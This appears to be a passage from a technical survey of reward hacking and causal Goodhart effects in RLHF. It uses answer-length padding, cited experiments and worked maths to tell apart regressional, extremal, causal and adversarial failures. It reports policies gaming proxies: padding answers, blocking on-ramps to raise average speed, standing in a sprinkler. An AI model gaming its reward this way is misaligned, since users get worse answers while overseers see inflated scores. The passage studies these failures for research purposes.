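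Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as $n$ grows, the true reward under best-of-n sampling either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. They treat the true reward as a function of the score alone, which is valid because best-of-n sampling doesn't change the true reward associated with a given score. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, warn that a reward model with a small average error under the reference policy may still produce a poor policy, since exponential weighting can magnify mild errors where the reward is large. These failures come from selecting on the score, so they are not causal Goodhart.

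The result holds for one prompt at a time. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Answers to prompt A score 0 or 1 with equal probability, and answers to prompt B score 1 or 2 with equal probability. An answer that scores 1 has a true value of 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, so the average true value of answers that score 1 is 0.5 across both prompts. With $\beta = 1$, 73 percent of the optimal policy's answers to prompt A score 1, compared with 27 percent for prompt B, and the average rises to 0.73. If the two true values were swapped, it would fall to 0.27. A developer who pools prompts could therefore see the relationship between score and true value shift even though it hasn't changed on either prompt.

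### Which levers training moves

Padding is also a kind of reweighting. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so any new policy can be described by the factor by which it multiplies each answer's probability. This factor depends only on the score for the exact optimum, but for the policy that can only pad, it is $e^{E - 1/2}$, which depends on padding. Among answers of length 2, those with more padding and less content become more common, so the average value of answers of that length falls. Causal Goodhart therefore depends on which features of an answer training can change, as well as on what the reward model scores.

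Developers cannot use the exact optimum directly because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, sampling one word from it would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning only approximates it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that a policy's shortfall on the penalized objective equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the exact optimum. In the worked example, the optimum scores $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$ and the padding policy scores $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$. The shortfall of 0.15 is $\beta = 0.3$ times the padding policy's KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the optimum.

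Padding is an inefficient way to raise the score. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, the padding policy gains 0.30 points, while the best possible policy would gain 0.42. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that a policy whose reward is nearly the best possible for its divergence must be close to the exact optimum. A developer who knew the best attainable score could use this result to rule out pure padding, but nobody knows that score for a real language model.

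Some changes are also harder to learn than others. Suppose that shifting content is $c$ times as costly as shifting padding, so that a shift of $a$ units costs $0.15ca^2$. The best policy then adds $1/c$ units of content and still adds one unit of padding, and true value changes by

$$\frac{0.8}{c} - 0.2.$$

If content takes twice as much effort to produce, true value rises by 0.2. At four times the effort, true value doesn't change, and beyond that it falls. The reward model scores only length in every case.

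*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a close precedent in how people respond to automated decisions. Its running example is a company that screens software engineers by their open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule by contributing more will improve. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's rating without improving their skill. Miller and colleagues call the first response improvement and the second gaming.

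They also show that a score based only on a non-causal feature can improve the outcome. In their example, a cause $X$ raises the outcome $Y$, and $Y$ raises a feature $Z$, which is all the classifier uses. People can change $X$, $Z$ or both, with some effort. If changing both together takes less effort than changing $Z$ alone, people raise $X$ as well, and $Y$ improves. If the effort needed to change one doesn't depend on changing the other, they change only $Z$, and $Y$ stays the same. For a trained policy, the KL penalty and the difficulty of learning each change take the place of this effort.

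### Two ways a correlate stops predicting

When the padding policy adds one unit of padding to the average answer, the relationship between length and true value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid L] = 0.3L - 0.5.$$

The slope is the same as before, but the true value of an answer of any given length is half a point lower. The correlation between score and true value among the new answers is still 0.51, so a developer who checked only whether the new policy's high-scoring answers were better than its low-scoring ones would find nothing wrong. But when an answer from the padding policy is paired with one from the reference policy, the padded answer gets the higher score 69 percent of the time and has the higher true value only 43 percent of the time.

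New labels would not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the best-fitting reward model generally changes as the policy moves, so the original becomes outdated even with unlimited data. The constant shift is an exception. Equal padding cancels out of every comparison, so a reward model trained on pairs of padded answers would reward length exactly as much as the old one. If the developer then repeated the process with the padded policy as the new reference, true value would fall by another 0.2 in each round.

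If the policy instead pads every answer to the same length, $L = 2$, every answer scores 0.6 and true value is $Q - 0.4$. The score no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because length doesn't vary. If small random differences in length remain and are unrelated to content, the slope becomes $-0.2$, the effect of length on a reader when content is fixed. New comparisons would then train a reward model to penalize length. A cap on answer length can push a policy toward this situation, since answers that would have differed in length all end near the cap.

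Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when a reward model's score is approximated as a linear function of features, each feature's weight depends on the answers used for the measurement. A weight measured on a fixed test set may therefore not hold for the optimized policy's answers.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on the same comparison between a reference policy and an optimized one. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation with the true reward under the reference policy, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

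$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r, V) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] < \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[V].$$

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse if optimized. The base policy's performance is the threshold, so a policy with mediocre results does not count as hacking if it still improves on the base policy.

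In one example, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulator influence many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Under ordinary human driving, high speeds and short commutes go together because both result from light traffic. The cars trained on this reward block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely and average speed rises, while the drivers behind them wait indefinitely.

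Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments. The table gives the true reward of the base policy, a policy optimized without a penalty, and the best policy they obtained by penalizing divergence from the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
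| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended below its starting point, but the proxies failed for different reasons. The tomato robot could stand in a sprinkler from which all the plants looked watered, which raises the indicator directly, as blocking the ramps does. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions, and the insulin proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In both of these cases, the designer chose the wrong thing to reward. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward, so its figures measure agreement with another model. The last column also reports the penalty strength that worked best, which is hard to identify without the true reward.

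The length score from the worked example meets the correlation requirement, and the padding policy lowers average true value from 0 to −0.2, so this is reward hacking under the definition, even though the correlation still holds within the new policy's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues describe hacking as a correlation that breaks down under optimization, but their formal condition concerns only the average true reward. It therefore also covers failures of pure selection, such as the three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* at $\beta = 0.01$. It excludes some harmful padding. For example, a policy that adds half a unit of content and one unit of padding is not hacking because it raises true value by 0.2, although without the padding the gain would have been 0.4.

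Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true value. With $\rho$ for the correlation under the base policy, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_V$ for the standard deviations of score and true value there, and $\Delta$ for the change in an average,

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

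The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favors answers that the reference policy almost never gives. The bound holds for any policy, however it was trained. In the worked example with a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, it guarantees that the exact optimum improves true value by at least 0.08 standard deviations (the actual gain is 0.22). For the padding policy, the bound is −0.10 and true value falls by 0.07. At $\beta = 0.3$, the bound is negative even for the exact optimum, which does well. So a positive bound rules out reward hacking, but a negative bound can occur with or without it.

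For policies that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy for differing from the base policy in how often it reaches each state, because small changes in action can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions but can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in states.

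### Length in trained language models

The worked example doesn't show whether real training changes content, padding or both. In an early investigation, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). Reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

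Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the old and new policies' scores within each group to see how much of the gain came with length. Gains within groups made up 2 percent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the two policies' lengths hardly overlapped. With a stronger KL penalty, which brought the lengths closer together, it was 15 percent.

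Longer answers alone do not show that a policy is padding. If the reward model in the worked example scored only content, the optimized answers would still be longer, because content takes up space, and half of the gain in score would appear among answers of equal length. None of the gain would appear there if the model scored only length. The WebGPT and RLCD results are closer to the length-only case, but the worked example is much simpler than a real reward model, and neither calculation shows whether the added length was useful.

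Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that looked only at length. The reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|,$$

with a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared this with simply drawing eight answers from the reference policy and keeping the longest. The table shows how often language-model judges preferred each method's answers to those of the reference policy, with average length in parentheses.

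| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone matched the learned reward model almost exactly. It also did better than selecting the longest answer, although the worked example predicts the opposite for a policy that can only pad. On WebGPT and RLCD it did so with shorter answers, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the difference, and the length reward must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, which the reference policy seldom produces, and so pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weaker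 without the penalty, which fits this explanation.

On WebGPT, judges preferred the longest of eight answers from the reference policy slightly less often than an ordinary answer, which suggests that length hardly predicted quality among the policy's answers to a given prompt. In the WebGPT preference data, by contrast, the longer answer won 55.7 percent of comparisons. Even perfect reweighting by length would gain little if the correlation between length and preference in the labels is missing from the policy's own answers.

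In one published sample, the policy's answer became both more accurate and more padded after training with the learned reward model. The multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterward it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed the other options at length, with some dubious physics.

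The judges in these experiments were language models that simulate human annotators. Singhal and colleagues caution that such judges may themselves favor long answers, so the win rates don't show whether true value rose. The role of the reward model is clearer, because answers did not get longer when Singhal and colleagues trained on a reward for harmlessness, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length.

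Later experiments found the same growth in newer models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers under standard training approached the maximum length the model could generate. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B against a reward model doubled the length of its answers on a chatbot benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that scales rewards by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens. Across the experiments, the variant did about as well as the standard method or better. This is stronger evidence of padding than length growth alone, because the model evidently didn't need most of the extra text to improve. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several methods that repeat preference training in rounds reached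 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by the third round, while their length-adjusted win rates stalled.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a fixed reward with one that is updated as the policy trains. Both are learned from expert demonstrations rather than labelers' comparisons. The fixed reward relied heavily on length. Optimizing it made the policy's answers longer and moved their lengths away from the experts', and the reward began to rank the two sets of answers in the wrong order. With the updated reward, the distance between the policy's and the experts' length distributions was less than a fifth of what it was with the fixed reward.

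The training algorithm can also contribute to length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some loss functions, including the one used in the popular algorithm GRPO, inherently favor certain lengths, regardless of the reward. *Cliff* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of GRPO that treats every token in an answer equally, and finds that it favors longer answers exactly when the correct answers in the policy's own samples are longer than the incorrect ones. If a program checks correctness, padding that doesn't help gets no extra reward in the next batch, whereas a fixed reward model that scores length would keep rewarding it.

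Tasks with checkable answers also show that the usefulness of added length depends on what the extra text contributes. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a direction in the model's parameter space along which answer length and reward increase together, with reward growing roughly as the logarithm of length. The extra text there is reasoning that can lead to a correct solution. *ToolRL* (2025) trained models to use software tools and added an explicit reward for longer reasoning. The reasoning got longer, but accuracy did not consistently improve, and in smaller models it sometimes got worse.

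## Causal Goodhart among the four variants of Goodhart's law

Rewarding length can produce disappointing answers even without padding, because length was an imperfect measure of quality from the start or because very long answers differ from the ones labelers compared. Garrabrant's LessWrong post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimization. Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more formally in 2018.

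### The four variants, shown with answer length

*Regressional Goodhart* is the shortfall that comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so the cases with the highest proxy scores tend to have a lot of noise as well as a high true value. A developer who keeps only the longest answers gets some that are long because they cover more and others that are long because the writer is wordy. In the earlier numerical example, the longest 1 percent of answers have an average true value of 1.1, compared with 2.2 for the best 1 percent. Garrabrant considers this the most benign variant, because the option with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected true value. It is also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ.

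*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a relationship seen at ordinary values fails at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. Under *model insufficiency*, the fitted relationship is too simple. If labelers compared answers of 50 to 400 words, the benefit of length could look linear even though it levels off and turns negative at 2,000 words. Under a *change in regime*, a different process takes over. For example, once an answer reaches the maximum length, the software cuts it off before the conclusion.

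Garrabrant gives a mathematical example of extremal Goodhart. A proxy and a goal are correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, but only points inside a large circle are possible. Someone draws several points and keeps the one with the highest proxy. At first, drawing more points improves both the proxy and the goal. With enough draws, though, the chosen point lies at the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal is only average.

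In *causal Goodhart*, raising the proxy fails to raise the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and starts practicing basketball. Similarly, a policy that pads its answers does not improve them, even if longer answers tend to be better.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires someone with a different goal. If a developer trains on the longest answers available online, a seller of vitamin pills who knows this could publish long answers that recommend the pills, and the developer would then select advertising along with length. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which the incentive comes from whoever sets the measure. They call it the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred more. A developer who paid writers by the word might get padding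 for the same reason.

### Three ways to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart by the variable that someone changes.

In a *shared cause intervention*, someone changes a common cause of the proxy and the goal. Their example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on both tests may rise, but those skills then account for less of the difference between students, so one score predicts the other less well. For a chatbot, the shared cause could be thoroughness. A policy that made every answer as thorough as possible would produce longer and better answers. The remaining differences in length would come mostly from wordiness, so rewarding length further would encourage padding.

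In an *intermediary intervention*, someone changes a variable on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. Suppose that writers with more useful material divide it into more sections, and that more sections make an answer longer. A policy could give every answer ten sections, even those with little useful material. The answers would get longer without becoming more useful, and their length would no longer depend on how much useful material they contained.

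In *metric manipulation*, someone sets the proxy directly, as a policy does when it pads.

The two definitions of causal Goodhart differ on whether changing the shared cause, thoroughness, counts as a Goodhart effect. Making every answer equally thorough can collapse the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect. It doesn't meet Garrabrant's earlier definition, which requires that the goal fail to rise, because the answers improve. Padding every answer equally, as in the worked example, meets only the earlier definition, because the answers get worse but the correlation survives. The earlier definition is more useful for judging a trained policy, because a developer cares more about whether the answers improved than about whether length still predicts which are best.

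A mistaken belief about causes is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model stops being accurate. If a developer wrongly believes that length itself makes answers better but merely selects long answers, the result is regressional or extremal Goodhart. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) likewise counts a failure as causal only if an action changes the causal structure.

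### The sampling test

Garrabrant's test for telling causal Goodhart from the other variants is whether the failure disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy instead of making the proxy high. A developer could apply this to length by drawing many answers from the reference policy and keeping those that are as long as the trained policy's answers to the same prompts. If the sampled answers are good and the trained policy's are not, the failure comes from how the trained policy produced the length. The worked example showed this pattern for answers of length 2. If the sampled answers are just as bad, the failure is regressional or extremal.

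The test is hard to apply to a policy that has moved far from its starting point. If the policy's answers in the worked example had an average length of 6, only about one reference answer in 90,000 would be that long. Those few might also be unusual in other ways.

Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction between sampling and producing. *Selection vs Control* (2019) contrasts processes that try many options and keep the best with processes that get only one attempt, such as a heat-seeking missile in flight. It notes that researchers developed reinforcement learning for the second kind of problem but often use it for the first, to search for a good policy. On this view, training a chatbot is also selection, but among policies instead of answers. Longer answers from one policy may tend to be more thorough, while among the policies that training can reach, those with longer answers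 may simply pad more. The sampling test therefore has to use answers from the reference policy, where the correlation between length and quality was found.

A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one that does best on a set of test questions has not changed how well any of them performs, so causal Goodhart cannot occur at that step. When someone must change the proxy, Garrabrant recommends first using statistical methods to check that it causes the goal. Manheim is less optimistic, because even randomized trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors.

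In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He believed that few AI systems acted in environments where it would matter, and that the systems that did could easily avoid it. Most of the human examples he could think of, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious to him.

### Causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used answer length as an AI example of causal Goodhart. They trained reward models on the preferences of a larger reward model, which stood in for people, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. They used the four-variant taxonomy to interpret the results. They described causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expected the two to look similar in their experiments.

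Gao and colleagues start from a proxy that equals signal plus noise. The noise is correlated with the proxy, but increasing the noise does not increase the signal. A reward model that rewards length has a similar flaw, except that length, unlike pure noise, is also correlated with quality. In both cases, some of the optimization goes into a part of the score that contributes nothing to the goal. A graph of true value against score would show a shortfall either way, so Gao and colleagues are right that it may not distinguish the two cases.

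But their example blurs the difference between selecting long answers and producing them. They suppose that informative answers are both longer and better, and conclude that selecting on the proxy yields longer answers that are no better. If informativeness links length to quality, however, answers *selected* for length will be more informative on average, and therefore better. The conclusion does hold for a policy that *adds* length without information. Garrabrant's test draws this distinction, which matters in practice because a developer can avoid causal Goodhart, but not regressional Goodhart, by selecting. The resemblance between the two also weakens if padding does harm. Under the simple noise model, true value keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, but a policy that wastes the reader's time can lower true value from the start.

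Gao and colleagues used both best-of-n sampling, which only selects among responses, and reinforcement learning, which can teach the policy to pad them. Reinforcement learning initially had the larger gap between proxy score and true score, as one would expect if the policy were padding, but it later reached a higher true score than best-of-n sampling. Causal Goodhart was therefore probably not the main cause of failure in that experiment. This evidence is limited, however, because the larger reward model may itself have favored padding.

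Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score answers as if this holds at any length. They report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They attribute most of the eventual decline in true score to extremal Goodhart.

Length can be an example of both variants because extremal Goodhart depends on how long the answer is, while causal Goodhart depends on how it became long. If a policy pads a 200-word answer to 300 words, the failure is purely causal because the length is still ordinary. If it answers a simple question with 5,000 words of relevant material, the failure is purely extremal. A 5,000-word answer that is mostly repetition combines both failures.

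### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. A seven-foot basketball player is still better on average than a shorter one, so height is still a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. This objection is largely correct. Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart effects by the collapse of a relationship, but in their model of the regressional variant, the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same. The category is still useful as a baseline, because an optimized policy's true performance will fall somewhat short of its score even if nothing else goes wrong.

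The post also objects that the adversarial category is very broad, and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions are statistical. This makes it hard to show that the four categories cover every case without overlapping. The post's author had come to accept the mixture of definitions as probably the best anyone could do. Manheim pointed out in a reply that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He added that every failure involving several agents is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

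Manheim uses "adversarial" to describe who causes the failure and the other labels to describe how it happens. Whether a padding policy is an adversary then depends on whether it has a goal of its own. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and they thought their models were too weak to do that. A policy can learn to pad without trying to manipulate the proxy, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

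*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes a more general criticism, that the taxonomy separates cases without fully formalizing the problem. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, presents an alternative that puts everything in causal terms. Every Goodhart failure becomes a mistake about a causal diagram, of one of three kinds:

- a mistake about *structure*, such as believing that length makes an answer better when thoroughness causes both;
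- a mistake about *function*, such as assuming that the benefit of length is a straight line;
- a mistake about *randomness*, such as underestimating how often answers are long by chance.

This scheme is tidier, and it distinguishes a diagram that was always wrong from one that became wrong because someone acted on it. But it classifies the mistakes of whoever chose the proxy. A developer may know that length is only a correlate and still use a reward model that scores it, for lack of a better one. The policy will still pad its responses, and Garrabrant's categories describe that behavior more directly.

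The taxonomy also has no obvious place for a proxy that measures only part of what matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes these *subset proxies* from proxies that are merely correlated with the goal. In one example, true value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both nonnegative, and limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Starting from 3 units of each, maximizing happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. The harm comes from taking resources away from beauty. This is not causal Goodhart, because happiness does contribute to the goal. Gao and colleagues discuss failures of this kind under extremal Goodhart.

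### Causal mistakes by the learning algorithm

An algorithm can also make a causal mistake when the reward is correct. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small test of this. A dog wants to walk in the sun without a coat or in the rain with one. The weather depends on air pressure, which the dog can't observe, but the house has a barometer. Pressing a button on the barometer sets the reading to high without affecting the pressure. Ashton classifies pressing the button as metric manipulation.

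The dog earns 8 points for leaving without a coat when it is sunny and 4 for leaving with one when it rains. It loses 8 points for a wrong choice and 1 point for each period it waits or presses the button. Pressure is high half the time, the barometer is right 90 percent of the time, and the weather matches the earlier pressure 90 percent of the time. After a genuine high reading, sun follows 82 percent of the time, and leaving without a coat earns 5.1 points on average. After the dog presses the button, sun follows half the time, and leaving without a coat earns zero on average. The best strategy is to wait for a genuine high reading.

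Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C, which learns only from its current policy, found the best strategy every time and averaged 4.15 points. In all ten runs, DQN, which also learns from stored experience, pressed the button whenever the reading was low, and it averaged 2.05. When Ashton let DQN observe the pressure directly, it stopped pressing the button. In a variant where pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, DQN again learned to press the button in every run, and A2C again did not.

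Ashton suggests that DQN failed because its stored experience did not record whether the dog had just pressed the button. Genuine and forced high readings looked the same, so the good results of genuine readings made forced ones seem worthwhile. This explanation is plausible, but Ashton did not test it separately.

A2C's success supports Garrabrant's view that an AI system can avoid causal mistakes, at least in a simple problem with a correct reward. The dog lost points by pressing the button, but a policy trained with a learned reward model that scores length gains points by padding. Even an algorithm that tracked the effects of its actions perfectly would learn to pad, just as the dog would learn to press the button if it earned points for the reading instead of the weather.

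Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that learning from causally structured data without accounting for that structure drives the proxy and the true goal apart. Their formalism covers an ordinary confounder (a shared cause, such as thoroughness), a structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade. The result gives no reason to think that causal structure in the data weakens Goodhart's law by itself. It also doesn't imply that a learner that accounts for the structure would be safe, since such a learner could still have the wrong reward.

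### Telling the variants apart

The table applies the four variants to a reward model that scores length. "Selection" here means choosing among existing answers by their length.

| Variant | What breaks | Can selection alone cause it? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Nothing breaks, but length also reflects things other than quality | Yes | Longer sampled answers are better, but the longest are not the best |
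| Extremal | The relationship between length and quality changes at unusual lengths | Yes | Sampled answers get worse beyond a certain length, even without padding |
| Causal | Length increases without the thoroughness that usually accompanies it | No | The policy's answers are worse than sampled answers of the same length to the same prompts |
| Adversarial | Someone with another goal makes long answers serve that goal | Yes, if the adversary has already added answers to the pool | Selection by length works again once the adversary's answers are removed |

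## How it differs from overoptimizing a noisy reward

An optimized policy can score well but give disappointing answers for reasons other than padding. Every reward model makes errors, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring answers will pick some whose scores are too high by accident. This is regressional Goodhart, and in simple cases one can calculate how much true value is lost.

### Expected value given the score

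Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, $r = V + Z$, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. An answer with score $s$ and true value $v$ must have an error of $s - v$. Among answers with score $s$, the density of true value is therefore proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-v)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\right).$$

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where $v/\mathrm{Var}(V) = (s-v)/\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. Solving for $v$ gives

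$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

Gao and colleagues prove the formula for any means and show that it holds approximately when the error isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds.

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 1. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The average true value is only half the average score, but drawing more answers still raises it. Even if the error had ten times the variance of true value, the best of 1,000 would be better on average than the best of 16.

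If the error is independent of true value and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic and exponential errors, then expected true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true value. If it does fall, something other than this kind of noise must be the cause.

A reward model fitted to plentiful data may already include the shrinkage. In the earlier example, where the developer fitted the score to true value by least squares, the average true value at each length equaled the score. Such a model doesn't overstate the value of the answers it selects, but it still misses many of the best ones because length is a poor guide to quality.

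Calling a reward model's error "noise" can mislead, because the model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. The error is a fixed property of the text and looks random only to someone who can't predict it. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a bonus for every added sentence, a policy can learn to raise $Z$ while $V$ stays the same or falls, which is causal Goodhart. The formula above then no longer applies, because it describes answers from the reference policy.

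### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this decline with human labels would have been expensive. In their 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept a tenth for testing. They trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized GPT-3 policies against them. The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no random mistakes.

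They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, setting that policy's average score to 0. The gold score rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ by method and proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$.

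Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-$n$ curve using results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted new results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

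The KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve its gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

### What the coefficients can identify

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ as the shortfall from regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

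The noise model partly supports this reading. The highest of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and for large $n$ the distance $d$ is close to $\sqrt{\ln n}$. With normal noise, the true value of the best of $n$ answers therefore rises roughly linearly with $d$ and $\beta$ is zero, so a clearly positive $\beta$ needs another explanation.

But padding can affect either coefficient. In the worked example, increasing the average amount of padding by $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$, so $d = \delta/\sqrt{2}$. The score rises by $0.42d$ and true value falls by $0.28d$. Both changes are linear in $d$, so the loss of true value would appear in $\alpha$, where Gao and colleagues look for regressional Goodhart.

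Now suppose the policy adds content and padding in equal amounts until it has added half a unit of each, then runs out of new content and only pads. True value climbs to 0.3 and then declines, returning to 0 once the policy has added two units of padding in total. The curve bends, so the damage would appear in $\beta$. Yet each unit of length by itself lowers true value by the same 0.2 throughout, and no relationship changes at extreme values.

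The curves are therefore useful for prediction but don't reveal the mechanism. The reinforcement-learning form still fits well when *RePO* (2025), which trains a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, replaces $d$ with an average reward margin and the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4.

### Comparing the two methods at equal scores

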